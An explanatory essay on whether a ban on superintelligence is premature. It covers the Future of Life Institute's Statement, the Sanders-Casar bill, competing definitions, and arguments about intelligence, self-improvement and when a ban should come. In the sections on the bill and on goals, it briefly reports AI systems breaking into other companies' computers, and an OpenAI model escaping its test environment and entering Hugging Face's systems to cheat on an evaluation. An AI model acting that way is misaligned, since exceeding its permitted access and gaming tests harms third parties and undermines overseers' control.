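# Is it premature to ban superintelligence? The objection that the technology is distant or impossible

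## What would be banned, and four meanings of "premature"

Superintelligence is hypothetical artificial intelligence that would greatly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, including research, programming, planning and persuasion. Nobody has built it, but many leading AI companies say they want to. Since October 2025, a growing campaign has asked governments to ban it before it is built. In September 2026, two members of the US Congress introduced a bill to do so, and *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that a British bill has the same aim. A common objection is that a ban would be premature because superintelligence may never exist, is many decades away, or is not understood well enough to regulate.

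The strength of that reply depends on what the ban would cover and what "premature" means. People on both sides are often imprecise about both.

### What counts as superintelligence

To meet the definition, a system would have to be far better than the best humans at nearly everything. Chess programs beat every human player but do nothing else, so they are not superintelligent. The general-purpose models behind today's chatbots and coding agents can do a much wider range of tasks. They do better than most specialists at some of them, but are unreliable at others that an ordinary office worker handles easily.

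Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system about as capable as a person across most cognitive work. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) places superintelligence a step beyond AGI and treats both as theoretical. But when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that the model might qualify as AGI (Walker, 2026, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*).

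Politicians use the word more freely. President Donald Trump said in September 2026 that he would call AI in general "superintelligence", because "artificial" makes it sound fake. Sen. Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent sponsoring the bill in the Senate, described superintelligence in a post as a mind smarter than any human that can also operate beyond human control. The usual definition doesn't include that second element, so a superintelligence could be perfectly obedient. Whether it would be is a separate question, and the one that most worries the campaigners.

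### The Statement on Superintelligence

The campaign's best-known text is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute launched in October 2025. The institute is a think tank, founded in 2014, that works on large-scale risks from new technology. On 22 October, plex (2025) shared the wording on a discussion forum under the same title.

The one-sentence Statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to last until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. This makes it a conditional ban, though some signers do not consider it a ban at all. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures, in a remark quoted in the institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders,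 Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026). Russell is right that the Statement leaves a way out, but developers would be under a prohibition like any other until both conditions hold, and the Statement sets no date by which anyone must check whether they do.

An early count in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* was over 50,000 signatures. The Future of Life Institute's page for the Statement later listed 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition run by the campaign group Ekō. The total has since passed 100,000. Most signers are members of the public. The prominent signers have unusually varied backgrounds, including the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

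Along with the Statement, the institute released a US poll that bears on the second condition. In the poll, 64% of respondents said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the current unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded from the poll that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. He seems to have based this on the 5% figure, and if so he overstated the result, because the remaining 95% includes people who are undecided. The 64% figure, which is still a clear majority, is the better one to use.

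The Statement's one sentence does not specify which activities count as "development", who would declare that a scientific consensus exists, or how any government would enforce the rule. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, has drafted an international agreement that tries to fill in such details. The most detailed attempt in the United States is the Sanders bill.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

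Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. The Senate version is S. 5493. The announcement from Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, relied on the events of that summer, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all acknowledged that their AI systems had broken into other companies' computers.

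The wording, or at least the public descriptions of it, changed between the two dates. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary from Sanders and Casar released with the announcement, counted a system as superintelligent if it met either of two criteria. The first was that it showed, or could easily be modified to show, abilities that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". The second was that it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for instance by overthrowing the US government.

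The "match or exceed" test is much weaker than the one in the Statement, which requires a system to significantly outperform all humans on essentially all tasks. Under the summary's test, a system need only equal "human" performance, which could mean that of an average person, on a broad range of tasks. This lower bar makes the ban wider, and it covers AGI. The test is very close to the definition of AGI in another Senate bill, S. 2604, a 2025 defence bill that the legislation tracker BillTrack50 summarises as covering AI that could match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks.

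In the bill as introduced, the first test is whether a system beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, according to Stan (2026) in *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI*. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, and Roll Call both wrote "exceeds". None of the three mentions systems that only match human performance, which suggests that the sponsors raised the threshold slightly after the announcement. It is still well below the Statement's. A system slightly better than a typical professional at 60% of cognitive tasks would arguably be illegal under the bill, but nowhere near superintelligent in the Statement's sense. The second test remains, with "destruction" added to "disempowerment". A system with a few very dangerous skills could meet it even if it were poor at most other things.

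Lawmakers have not settled on one definition of superintelligence either. S. 2938, a 2025 bill from Sen. Josh Hawley, would have the government evaluate advanced AI. Legisletter's *S. 2938* lists the bill's marks of superintelligence as long autonomous operation, matching or exceeding human cognition across most domains, and the potential to modify itself to escape control. Even the Future of Life Institute is inconsistent, since its press release drops "significantly" and replaces "essentially all" with "most".

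| Wording | Ability required | Compared with | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement (Future of Life Institute) | significantly outperform | all humans | essentially all cognitive tasks |
| Press release for the Statement (Hardin) | outperform | all humans | most cognitive tasks |
| Bill summary, 3 September (Sanders and Casar) | match or exceed | human cognitive performance | a broad range of domains or tasks |
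| Bill as introduced, first test (Stan) | beat | human cognitive performance | most domains or tasks |
| S. 2938 (Legisletter) | match or exceed, with long autonomy and possible self-modification | human cognition | most domains |
| S. 2604, defining AGI (BillTrack50) | match or exceed | human intelligence | most cognitive tasks |

In what follows, "superintelligence" without qualification has the Statement's meaning.

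The bill would permanently ban superintelligence. A separate clause would ban systems that show any of six "precursor" traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill would also pause work on advanced AI, which a summary of its sections defines by a threshold of 10^25 computing operations in training. The leading models of 2026 already exceed that threshold. Stan reports that the pause would start at once and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had hired all its staff and written clear rules. From then on, companies could build or sell advanced AI only if the department had granted them a charter. Developers would also have to submit plans before starting work on a system and get approval before releasing it. The department would work with the State Department towards agreements banning superintelligence worldwide.

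People who break the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare to existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The summary also includes a "corporate death penalty" for companies, a phrase that normally means forced dissolution. According to *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a hostile analysis in the libertarian magazine Reason, the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. A developer who knowingly ran a serious risk of producing a forbidden system could therefore be guilty without intending to produce one.

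The bill is unlikely to become law soon. Cappelletti gave it "long odds" in a Congress under Republican control, even though several employees of leading AI companies had endorsed it. Trump has also resisted calls for more oversight of the industry. If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. In an interview released on 11 November, Casar called for a "skinny bill" in the next Congress, aimed only at recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI, which then does the same.

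### Four claims in one word

People can oppose the bill without thinking it premature, because some objections would hold even if superintelligence were close. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, allowed in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026) that a pause might be necessary, perhaps for several years, but objected that this ban was permanent and unilateral. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted a more measured approach. Others, including some in the tech industry, resist a compulsory pause at home unless other countries agree to one too.

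The prematurity objection is that governments should not prohibit superintelligence now because of what the technology is, how far away it is, or how little anyone knows about it. This objection combines several claims, which have different consequences for a ban.

Some people who call a ban premature mean that the concept of superintelligence is incoherent. On this view, "outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks" does not describe a property that a machine could have or lack, perhaps because intelligence is not a single quantity. A ban would then prohibit nothing definite, and neither inspectors nor developers could establish whether a system had violated it. In practice, officials would probably invent their own test, and the ban would apply to whatever that test measured.

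Others understand the concept well enough but think that nothing could ever satisfy it, just as everyone knows what a perpetual-motion machine would be but physics rules it out. If superintelligence is impossible, a ban on it is pointless, because there would never be a violation to prevent. But this objection applies only to the ban itself. The 10^25 pause would bind companies that exist today whether or not superintelligence is possible, so an objector who thinks it is impossible still has to address the rest of the bill separately.

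A third group thinks that superintelligence is possible but distant, so a ban now would be too early. This is the only version of the objection that is strictly about time, and it will stop applying once superintelligence is close enough. It depends on estimates of both how far away superintelligence is and the lead time, meaning the years between deciding on a ban and having one in force and enforced. If the lead time is five years, legislators could wait for decades if superintelligence is forty years away, but only about one year if it is six years away, which would make delay much riskier.

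Finally, "premature" can mean that superintelligence is too poorly understood for anyone to write good rules about it, so a ban would be badly targeted. For example, legislators might limit training compute and later find that dangerous systems fell below the limit while harmless ones exceeded it. Someone can hold this view and still expect superintelligence within three years. People who hold it would want legislators to learn more before fixing the rules, or at least to write rules that are easy to revise. Waiting would help only if people learned more in the meantime.

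These claims are not all compatible. Saying that superintelligence is fifty years away assumes that the term refers to something definite, so nobody can hold both the incoherence claim and the distance claim outright. A sceptic can reasonably use one as a fallback for the other ("there is no such thing, and if there is, it is far away"), but each claim needs its own support. Rapid progress in AI counts against the distance claim but does little to show that the concept makes sense. Similarly, a convincing argument that superintelligence is possible would not address the worry about badly aimed rules.

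The answers can also depend on how superintelligence is defined. Someone could consistently believe that superintelligence as the Statement defines it is impossible and that a system meeting the bill's first test will be on sale next year. That person would consider the Statement's proposed ban pointless but think the bill would outlaw a real product.

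## The view that superintelligence is incoherent or impossible

Sceptics who think superintelligence is incoherent or impossible appeal to the nature of intelligence, the limits of self-improvement and theorems about computation. Some add that machines have no goals, so even a brilliant one would be no threat. Most of these arguments contain some truth, but they usually fall well short of showing that superintelligence is impossible.

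### Intelligence is not a single quantity

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired magazine, argued in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a 2017 essay in The Technium, that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept because there are many kinds of thinking, each with its own scale. Popular accounts of superintelligence often place minds on a single line that runs from mice to geniuses and then to machines far beyond them. Kelly argued that if intelligence were a line, scientists could rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel and an octopus along it, and they have no way to do so. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could manage, but its mind is dim in other respects.

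Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford about the social and economic impact of AI, went further in *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, published in Persuasion in July 2026. He considers intelligence a subjective judgment, closer to beauty or virtue than to anything measurable. He draws on the psychologist Howard Gardner, whose 1983 theory distinguishes several intelligences, including linguistic, spatial and musical, and he thinks comparing machines with people is pointless. Passing the bar exam, for example, does not show that a chatbot can practise law, because lawyers do not spend their days answering exam questions.

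Kaplan is right that a machine might pass the exam and still be a poor replacement for a lawyer. But that claim compares a machine with a person at the task of practising law. Although such comparisons can be difficult, clients and employers make them without needing a theory of intelligence.

The Statement's definition can rest entirely on comparisons of this kind. Suppose a decathlete beats every rival in all ten events. That athlete wins under any scoring system, however many points officials give a long jump relative to a shot put. Likewise, a system that beat the best humans at every cognitive task would outperform them however anyone weighted the tasks, even if no sensible weighting existed. The definition says "essentially all", so a system could lose at a few tasks and still qualify. The weighting then matters a little, because a critic could claim that those few tasks were the important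 ones. This makes the boundary fuzzy, but the concept still has a meaning.

One can accept most of Kelly's premise and still believe in general intelligence. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) defines general intelligence as the ability to achieve a broad range of goals in a broad range of environments, and argues that any single-number measure of it would be arbitrary. The paper predicts that AI will combine superhuman ability in some areas with errors that few humans would make. If so, people may disagree for a long time about whether a given system is superintelligent.

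Kelly also argues from engineering that no design can be best at everything, so specialised minds will outperform one that does a bit of everything. After two centuries of industry, machines as a group beat people at speed, lifting and precise cutting, but no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does.

A superintelligence only has to beat humans, who face trade-offs of their own, such as limited skull size. Trade-offs would be a serious problem if it had to beat every specialised machine. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a reply to Kelly and to the writer Erik Hoel, argues that the trade-offs constraining evolved minds need not constrain artificial ones. Software is also much easier to combine than machinery. Bolting a crane to a racing car makes both worse, but a program that uses a chess engine plays no worse if it can also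 use a calculator. General systems have also improved at many tasks at once. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) describes GPT-6 as still narrow, because it can solve Millennium Prize problems but cannot do a video editor's job, but he says it is better than GPT-3 at basically everything.

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, argued in a 2017 essay that there is no such thing as general intelligence, only intelligence for particular problems. He inferred this from the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no method does better than random guessing when averaged over all possible problems. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered the essay passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

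The theorem leaves room for something more general than a person, because it covers "all possible problems", and in most of those the past gives no hint of the future. The real world has patterns. Yudkowsky illustrates the point with coin flips. A program that always gives heads a 73% chance is ideal for a coin that lands heads 73% of the time and bad for most others. A more general rule, which goes back to Laplace, puts the chance of heads at (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails. It starts at one half and rises to 5/6 after four heads in a row. Within a few hundred flips it does about as well as the fixed program on the 73% coin, and it can learn any other bias too. But it would never detect that a coin was strictly alternating between heads and tails, which a person would spot quickly. So the person is more general than Laplace's rule, and the rule is more general than the fixed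 guess, even though none of them would beat chance in a universe without patterns.

### A formal measure, and its limits

Whether general intelligence can be a quantity at all is a question that Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to settle by writing one down. Shane Legg later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter is a theorist of machine learning. They report that standard intelligence tests, properly used, all measure roughly the same thing in humans, a finding that Kaplan's appeal to Gardner leaves out. But machines' abilities need not come in the same bundle as ours, so they wanted a definition that did not depend on human tests. Informally, theirs is that intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Formally, the intelligence of an agent π is

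$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} V_\mu^\pi$$

The terms are as follows:

- π is the agent, meaning any rule for choosing the next action given everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, such as a game or a puzzle, which answers each action with an observation and a reward. E is the set of all environments whose behaviour a computer could describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
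- V is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment with a 10-bit description counts for 1/1,024 and one with a 20-bit description for about a millionth.

The score is the agent's average success across every environment, with simpler environments counting for more. The weighting is a version of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence.

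The resulting rankings are mostly what one would expect. An agent that acts at random scores low. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue also scores very low, because it can only play chess, which is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward scores higher than Deep Blue. Its score rises if it can remember two steps back, and rises again if it can plan two steps ahead. The highest score goes to AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every environment consistent with its experience and always takes the action with the highest expected reward.

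Legg and Hutter's measure is enough to refute the claim that general intelligence could not be a quantity even in principle, but it does not show that this quantity is the right one. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to performance across many environments but rejects using Occam's razor to weight them. When two agents have different strengths, other weights could reverse their ranking. Legg and Hutter also do not know where humans would rank. They suggest that people might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms, because so much of the brain is specialised for human senses. A machine could therefore outscore every human on this measure and still be worse than us at much of what we care about.

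The formula would not help an inspector either, because nobody can compute K exactly, and an agent's score depends on it. Legg and Hutter stress that they offer a definition and not a test. They compare it to randomness, which mathematicians can define precisely although no set of checks can prove that a sequence is random. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) tried to make the measure more usable, but acknowledged that building a practical test is not straightforward. AIXI is also uncomputable, so its place at the top of the scale is no evidence that anyone could build something near it.

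### Self-improvement must level off

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any person at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines. It could design a better machine, setting off an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic warned in September that automating AI research could set off such an explosion.

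Kaplan thinks the process of improvement would soon reach a limit. He gives the example of a web browser that takes ten seconds to fetch a page. A programmer might cut that to one second, then to a tenth of a second, but the gains must end because no browser can fetch a page before the user asks for it. He argues that almost everything in the real world reaches a point at which no further improvement is possible, and he sees no reason for AI to be different.

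He is surely right that there is a limit, but in his own example the browser becomes a hundred times faster before the limit constrains it. The impossibility claim requires a limit close to human ability, and the browser example gives no reason to expect one. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk by a critic of AI alarm, concedes that the smartest possible mind might be twice as smart as a person or sixty thousand times as smart, and that nobody knows how to find out. In the talk's analogy, people who had only ever seen cheetahs might have thought that nothing could go faster, but a motorcycle can. Evolution had no direct path to the motorcycle, and there may be minds that it could not reach either.

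Kelly asks why human intelligence could not already be at the maximum. He argues that temperature, speed and every other physical quantity known to science are finite, so presumably reason is too. It's a fair question, but he also grants that calculators and search engines far exceed us at arithmetic and memory, so we are clearly not at the limit in those respects. It would be an odd coincidence if evolution, which had to work with slow cells and limited energy, had reached the limit in all the others.

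Chollet's essay makes a better case for levelling off, because it gives a mechanism. He argued that intelligence depends on its surroundings. Children who grow up outside human culture do not develop normal human abilities, and people with exceptional IQs do not take over the world. Most of our problem-solving power is in books, tools and institutions, so a better brain improves only one part of a large system, and the other parts become bottlenecks. His main example was science, where he judged progress to be roughly linear even though scientists can use earlier discoveries to make later ones. He expected AI progress to follow a straight line or an S-curve.

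Yudkowsky replied that this kind of argument would also have ruled out humans. Chimpanzees depend on their surroundings too, and even the cleverest have never built a rocket, but humans, a related species, have walked on the Moon. He argued that we can infer little about what other designs could do from differences among people, because all human brains are built to nearly the same plan. In response to the point about accumulated culture, he cited AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that surpassed centuries of human knowledge of the board game Go by playing against itself for three days. In response to the point about bottlenecks, he said the world economy has grown exponentially because people find ways around shortages. He guessed that speeding up AI researchers' brains a thousandfold might speed up their progress only fiftyfold, but that would still be enormous.

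These replies vary in strength. The comparison with chimpanzees is good, and anyone who argues for a ceiling near human level has to answer it. Economic growth refutes Chollet's claim that self-feeding systems never grow exponentially in practice, but growth of a few per cent a year is far from an explosion. Go is an unusually easy case because a program can play millions of games without waiting for anything outside the computer. Kelly notes that finding out how cells age, by contrast, takes experiments as well as thought. Yudkowsky broadly agreed that recent scientific progress has been linear, though he blamed bureaucracy, and he did not present his reply as a full case for an explosion.

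The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence is a free lunch* quotes a simpler argument from the science fiction writer Ted Chiang. Chiang argues that plenty of people have IQs of 130 and some have 160, but none of them has managed to raise another person's IQ from 70 to 100, which is supposed to be easier. An important difference is that AI developers rewrite their systems all the time, and have made them much more capable by doing so, while nobody can open up a brain and rewrite it.

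An intelligence explosion is only one route to superintelligence. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) estimates that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, but he still expects extremely rapid progress. The economics blogger Noah Smith, who published Naam's article, wrote in its introduction that the AI of 2040 will look godlike with or without an explosion. Two months later, in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) doubted that the AI safety debate should centre on whether an explosion will happen.

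Chollet never held that superhuman AI was impossible. In a passage that Yudkowsky quotes, he wrote that "civilization as a whole" will create it. He denied that such an AI could then quickly build something greater on its own. Yudkowsky's reply gives the title of Chollet's essay as "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", but the Lifeboat Foundation's repost is titled *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, which is a weaker claim. Chollet has since started a research lab, Ndea. The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling* reports that the lab aims to build AI that can handle entirely new challenges with little extra training and improve itself through experience.

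### Attempts at a proof

A theorem would be more decisive than any of this. Iris van Rooij and colleagues offered one in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They claimed that finding the right program by learning from data is intractable, meaning roughly that the work grows so fast with the size of the problem that no realistic computer could finish it. They did not deny that a mind could be a kind of computation. Michael Guerzhoy restates and disputes their argument in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024).

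The proof begins with an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI and works under generous conditions. She can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution D. Each example pairs a situation s with something a person might do in it. She needs to find a program A, no longer than some fixed length, that does slightly better than chance at producing human-like behaviour:

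$$\Pr_{s \sim \mathcal{D}_n}[A(s) \in B_s] \ge \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \epsilon(n)$$

Here B is the set of all possible behaviours and B_s is the set of human-like ones in situation s, so the fraction is the success rate of picking a behaviour at random. The extra term ε(n) can be small, as long as it does not shrink too quickly as the size n of the situations grows. Dr Ingenia needs only a non-negligible chance of finding such a program. Van Rooij and colleagues call this task AI-by-Learning, and they make its requirements this weak to show that even a poor imitation of a human is out of reach.

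The next step involves Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem that computer scientists already consider intractable. The input consists of pairs (x, y), where x is a string of bits and y is a single bit. The problem guarantees that either some short program predicts y from x perfectly or no short program does appreciably better than a coin flip, and the task is to decide which is true.

The last step is to suppose that Dr Ingenia has a fast method for AI-by-Learning. Someone could feed it the pairs from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating each x as a situation and each y as a behaviour. If a perfect short program existed, the method would tend to find a program that beat chance, and if none existed it could not. Testing the result on fresh pairs would show which was the case, so the method would quickly solve a problem that has no quick solution. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no such method exists.

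Guerzhoy found a gap in that step. Dr Ingenia's method only has to work on human behaviour, but the proof applies it to pairs that could come from any distribution a computer can sample efficiently. Human behaviour is far more orderly than an arbitrary distribution. A person's chess moves obey the rules of chess, and the images people see are highly structured. A method could exploit this order and succeed on human data while failing on arbitrary data. The proof shows only that no method can learn everything, which computer scientists have known for decades.

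To show that the argument must contain an error, Guerzhoy applied it to a different task. If we replace human-like behaviour with correct labels for the pictures in ImageNet, a well-known image collection, every step still follows. The argument would then prove that learning to classify ImageNet is intractable, yet computers have done it well since 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell dark images from bright ones.

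The proof might be repairable, but Guerzhoy sees serious obstacles. Anyone repairing it would have to define "human-like" precisely enough to do mathematics with it, and account for the built-in assumptions of real learning systems, some of which suit the data very well. One repair would be to argue that people can carry out almost any algorithm, so some of their behaviour must be unlearnable. But working memory is small, people write down their intermediate steps, and most of the procedures they follow may already exist as computer code. Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that human-like AI is learnable, only that nobody has proved it unlearnable.

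Even if the proof were repaired, it would not show that superintelligence is impossible. The theorem is about learning to imitate people from records of their behavior, and a superintelligence would not have to resemble people or learn mainly from them. AlphaGo Zero, for example, learned Go without studying any human games.

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith make a broader argument in their 2022 book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. They say human intelligence comes from a complex system, like the weather or a living cell. Such systems keep changing their own make-up, respond to their surroundings and never settle into a stable pattern from which anyone could take representative samples. They argue that no mathematics we have can model these systems accurately. Since a computer can only run mathematical models, they conclude that no computer will ever have intelligence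 like ours.

The weak point in Landgrebe and Smith's argument is the assumption that a machine has to model the brain to match what the brain does. An aeroplane can fly without being a model of a bird. The argument is stronger for tasks that themselves involve predicting complex systems, such as forecasting a war, because there may be strict limits on how well anyone can do that. But those limits also apply to people, and the Statement's definition only requires a machine to do better than people. Landgrebe and Smith's book, published a few months before ChatGPT, also argues that machines will not master human language. They could reply that fluent conversation is not mastery, and they may be right, but the definition is about performance, and machines' performance at language has improved.

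### No goals of their own

Kaplan also argues that computers have no intentions beyond what people tell them to do. Even a superintelligent AI, in his view, would wait for input. His example is an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment in July 2026 and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards and told the model to attempt advanced exploitation. After breaking out, the model finished the task and reported the results rather than pursuing goals of its own.

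Whether machines can have goals of their own has no bearing on whether superintelligence is possible. The Statement defines superintelligence by how well a system performs cognitive tasks, regardless of who sets them, and Kaplan's own thought experiment assumes that someone has built such a system. He is arguing that it would be no more dangerous than its users. Anyone persuaded of this should call a ban unnecessary rather than premature, because if machines will never have goals of their own, a ban won't be needed later either.

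Kaplan's argument does not fully address the danger. He agrees that a malicious person could give a powerful AI terrible instructions, and says the person would be to blame. A government might accept that and still want nobody to have such a tool. Kaplan also calls any failure to carry out the user's intentions a bug. By his own account, the model broke into another company's systems to cheat on an evaluation, which was presumably not what OpenAI wanted. Calling this a bug doesn't make it less worrying, especially if a future system were more capable than the people trying to fix it.

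### What a ban would have to define

Even if superintelligence is possible in principle, it could be impossible to define in a law. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, raised this problem in a 2025 podcast debate, Liron Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*. Ball accepts that physics allows AI systems that could seriously endanger people, but he objects that any definition in a statute would also ban things people want.

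Ball described a system that has solved the outstanding problems of mathematics and compressed a century of scientific progress into a decade or less. It writes code and reasons about law better than any human, and it speeds up AI research. He guessed that such a system would exist by about 2030 without posing the risks that worry Tegmark. He expected a ban to cover it anyway, because in practice legislators would look at the latest model, allow the next one and forbid the one after that. He also argued that researchers would have to build large parts of a superintelligence to learn whether it was safe, so a ban would leave that work to a single officially approved group.

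How well the objection works depends on how a ban defines superintelligence. Ball's system would probably fall within the Sanders-Casar bill, which as introduced covers anything that beats human performance in most domains or tasks. It might well fall outside the Statement's definition, since it could still be worse than the best people at persuasion, managing staff or many other things. But a definition narrow enough to spare Ball's system might be of little use. Officials could not show a violation until a system was already better than everyone at nearly everything, and if the campaigners are right about the danger, that is late to find out. A developer could also stay within the law by leaving its system bad at a few things.

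Ball counts a system that accelerates AI research among the things people want, while many campaigners see it as exactly what a ban should stop. Better drafting won't settle this part of the disagreement, because it depends on how dangerous the system would be. In Shapira's debate, Tegmark answered that the law need not define superintelligence and could make companies prove to independent experts that their systems are safe. That may be a better policy, but it is an approval scheme rather than a ban on a defined technology.

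Kaplan goes further than Ball, concluding that a ban is defective on its face because no clear test separates today's AI from superintelligence, or dangerous research from harmless research. He thinks a ban would work only if it stopped all related research and took the leading systems off the market.

But most vague words have clear cases as well as doubtful ones. Some men are clearly bald, even though nobody can say how many hairs a man must lose to become bald. Similarly, a pocket calculator is clearly not superintelligent, and a system that beat the leading experts at their own work in every field anyone tested clearly would be. A law against superintelligence would apply to that system, even if lawyers disagreed about the cases in between. The law would apply to nothing only if clear cases were impossible, and none of the arguments above shows that they are.

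Legislators often work with concepts that nobody has precisely defined. Simon Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, recalls a remark by the philosopher John Dewey about legal personality, the status that lets a company own property and go to court. Scholars have never agreed on what legal personality is, and courts and legislators work "sometimes without any conception or theory at all". Dewey added that theory had more than once made particular cases harder to decide.

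Vagueness is a more serious problem in criminal law, because people need to know what could send them to prison, and the bill's maximum sentence is 20 years. American courts can strike down a criminal statute that does not give fair warning, but they do not demand precision. In *Nash v. United States* (1913), the Supreme Court rejected the argument that the Sherman Antitrust Act was too vague to carry criminal penalties, although guilt could depend on whether a restraint of trade was "undue". In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), it struck down a clause that lengthened sentences for people whose earlier crimes involved "a serious potential risk of physical injury". Judges applying the clause had to imagine a typical version of each crime, guess how risky it was and decide how much risk was too much.

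The bill's ban on traits that "could lead to" superintelligence would have the same problem if a judge had to estimate the chance that a trait would lead there. Listing six specific traits helps if they are clearly defined, because a developer can then check for a trait without predicting where it will lead. Casar's narrower proposal, a ban on recursive self-improvement, would also need a careful definition. Kaplan points out that programs have been translating and improving other programs since the early days of computing. A careless definition would therefore cover ordinary programming tools. The proposal would have to specify how much of the work of designing a new AI system a machine may do before the law applies.

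## The view that it is possible but too far off to legislate for

Some sceptics accept that machines could one day outperform people at everything, but think it makes no sense to legislate now. The best known is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and was Meta's chief AI scientist before he founded the company AMI Labs. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with a Google executive, he says he has no doubt that machines will eventually be as intelligent as humans in all domains. But he thinks superintelligence needs "a few conceptual breakthroughs" first.

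### Jet engines before the jet

LeCun has defended this view with an analogy since mid-2023, when, according to TechSpot, he told the BBC that asking how to make human-level AI safe was like asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before turbojets existed. The 21st Century Chronicle reported that he also said turbojets eventually became "incredibly reliable and safe".

Later in 2023 he applied the analogy to law in an interview with the Financial Times. Gizmodo's *Meta's Chief AI Guy Says Don't Regulate Us* reports that he compared regulating AI to regulating jet airlines before jets were invented. CoinGeek's version sets the comparison in the mid-1920s, about 15 years before the first jet flight. He called the debate on existential risk "very premature" because, he said, nobody had a system that could learn as well as a cat.

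A forum post, *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, quotes LeCun's fullest version of this view. He expects people to make AI safe by "iterative refinement", as they did with cars and aeroplanes. He says mistakes may hurt some people but "will not wipe out humanity", and that "we are discussing the sex of angels" until somebody has a half-credible design.

By October 2026 the analogy had changed. The Korean-language *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"* (Park, 2026) reports LeCun saying in Seoul that developing AI is safer than building jets if people set proper safety standards. This version assumes that people can write useful standards, which the earlier versions implied was not yet possible.

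His description of current AI has also shifted. In 2023 he said the models could not plan or really reason. In Seoul he said they only reproduce what people already know, except in mathematics and software development. That is a large exception for someone who thinks superintelligence is distant, because AI research is largely mathematics and software. He still expects slow progress. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports his view that, at the very best, researchers might be convinced within five years that they are on a good path to human-level AI.

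### What a lawmaker of the 1920s could have done

In 1925 the United States had no national law on the safety of civil aircraft. The following year Congress passed the Air Commerce Act, which provided for licensing pilots and inspecting aircraft, and required the Secretary of Commerce to investigate accidents and publish their causes. None of these duties depended on how an engine worked, so they were just as useful when jets arrived.

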